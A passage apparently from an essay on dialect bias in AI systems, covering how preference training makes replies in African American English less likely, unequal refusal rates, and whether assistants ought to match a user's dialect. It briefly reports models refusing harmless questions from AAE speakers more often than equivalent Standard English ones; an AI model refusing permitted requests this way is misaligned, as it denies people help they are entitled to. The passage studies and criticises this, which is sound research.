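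There is better evidence that preference training affects whether a model replies in the user's dialect. Kou and colleagues compared models before and after DPO and found that it usually made an AAE reply less likely when the user had written in AAE. This fits Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models favour SAE replies. Wu and colleagues tested only fully trained models, so the preference for SAE in their results could come from pretraining, preference training, or the fine-tuning on written examples in between.

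Unequal refusals are harder to trace to one stage of training. Pretrained models rarely refuse, and Chehbouni and colleagues' models almost never refused after training on helpful conversations alone, so refusals must come mostly from safety training. But pretraining could still lead a model to refuse AAE speakers more often, if the model had learned too little AAE to recognise a harmless question.

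Developers could separate these causes by asking the model to restate each message in its own words. If it restates an AAE message correctly but still refuses it more often than the SAE version, poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. If its restatement is wrong, it needs to learn the dialect, and new preference labels on refusals may not help much.

### What speakers want

Equal understanding and answers of equal substance hardly need a survey to justify them, because nobody benefits from being misunderstood or getting worse advice. Whether a model should also match a user's dialect depends on what AAE speakers want from a machine, and researchers have only recently begun to ask them.

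Wu and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Basoah and colleagues found that Black users of AI writing tools were hurt when a tool corrected their AAE. Sandoval and colleagues found that users want to choose when a model uses AAE. These findings are compatible, since someone can object to software that rewrites their sentences and still not want it to talk like them. Mire and colleagues leave open what a model should do and call for research with the communities that speak the dialect.

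One argument for matching the user's dialect is that people often adjust their speech to each other, so an assistant that always answers AAE in SAE may seem to be showing the user how they should have written. Another is consistency. If an assistant writes *colour* for a British user without being asked, it is already following the principle that a reply should suit the user's variety, and treating AAE differently would need a justification.

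One reason is that a spelling convention reveals much less about a person than a dialect associated with race. To match AAE without being asked, an assistant has to infer from a few sentences that the user speaks it. It will sometimes be wrong, and even when it is right, some users will feel that it has guessed their race. It also matters who is speaking, as with reclaimed slurs, and an assistant doesn't belong to the community whose speech it would borrow.

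The other reason is caricature. The AAE speakers on Wu and colleagues' team flagged more than a third of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped, though steering greatly reduced the exaggeration. Kou and colleagues' first attempt to teach matching also overdid the dialect, and their later training penalised this directly. This objection should weaken as models get better at imitation, but the objection about who is speaking would remain even if the imitation were perfect.

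Letting users choose which variety of English an assistant replies in avoids most of these problems. An assistant could offer a setting for this, which would work for Singlish or Scottish English as well as AAE. Steering could make the setting adjustable, since a developer can change β without retraining the model. The developer would still have to choose a default, and plain SAE without unnecessary formality is probably the least presumptuous choice for the assistant's own words.

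The default for the user's words should be the opposite. When someone asks for help with a poem, a message to a friend or a line of dialogue, the assistant should preserve the dialect unless the user asks for a change. If the purpose is unclear, as with a cover letter, it can ask, "Should I keep your dialect or put this in Standard English?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and leaves the choice with the writer. The assistant should avoid calling the wording "informal", which is a poor description of AAE. In a crisis, it should answer the message without discussing style.
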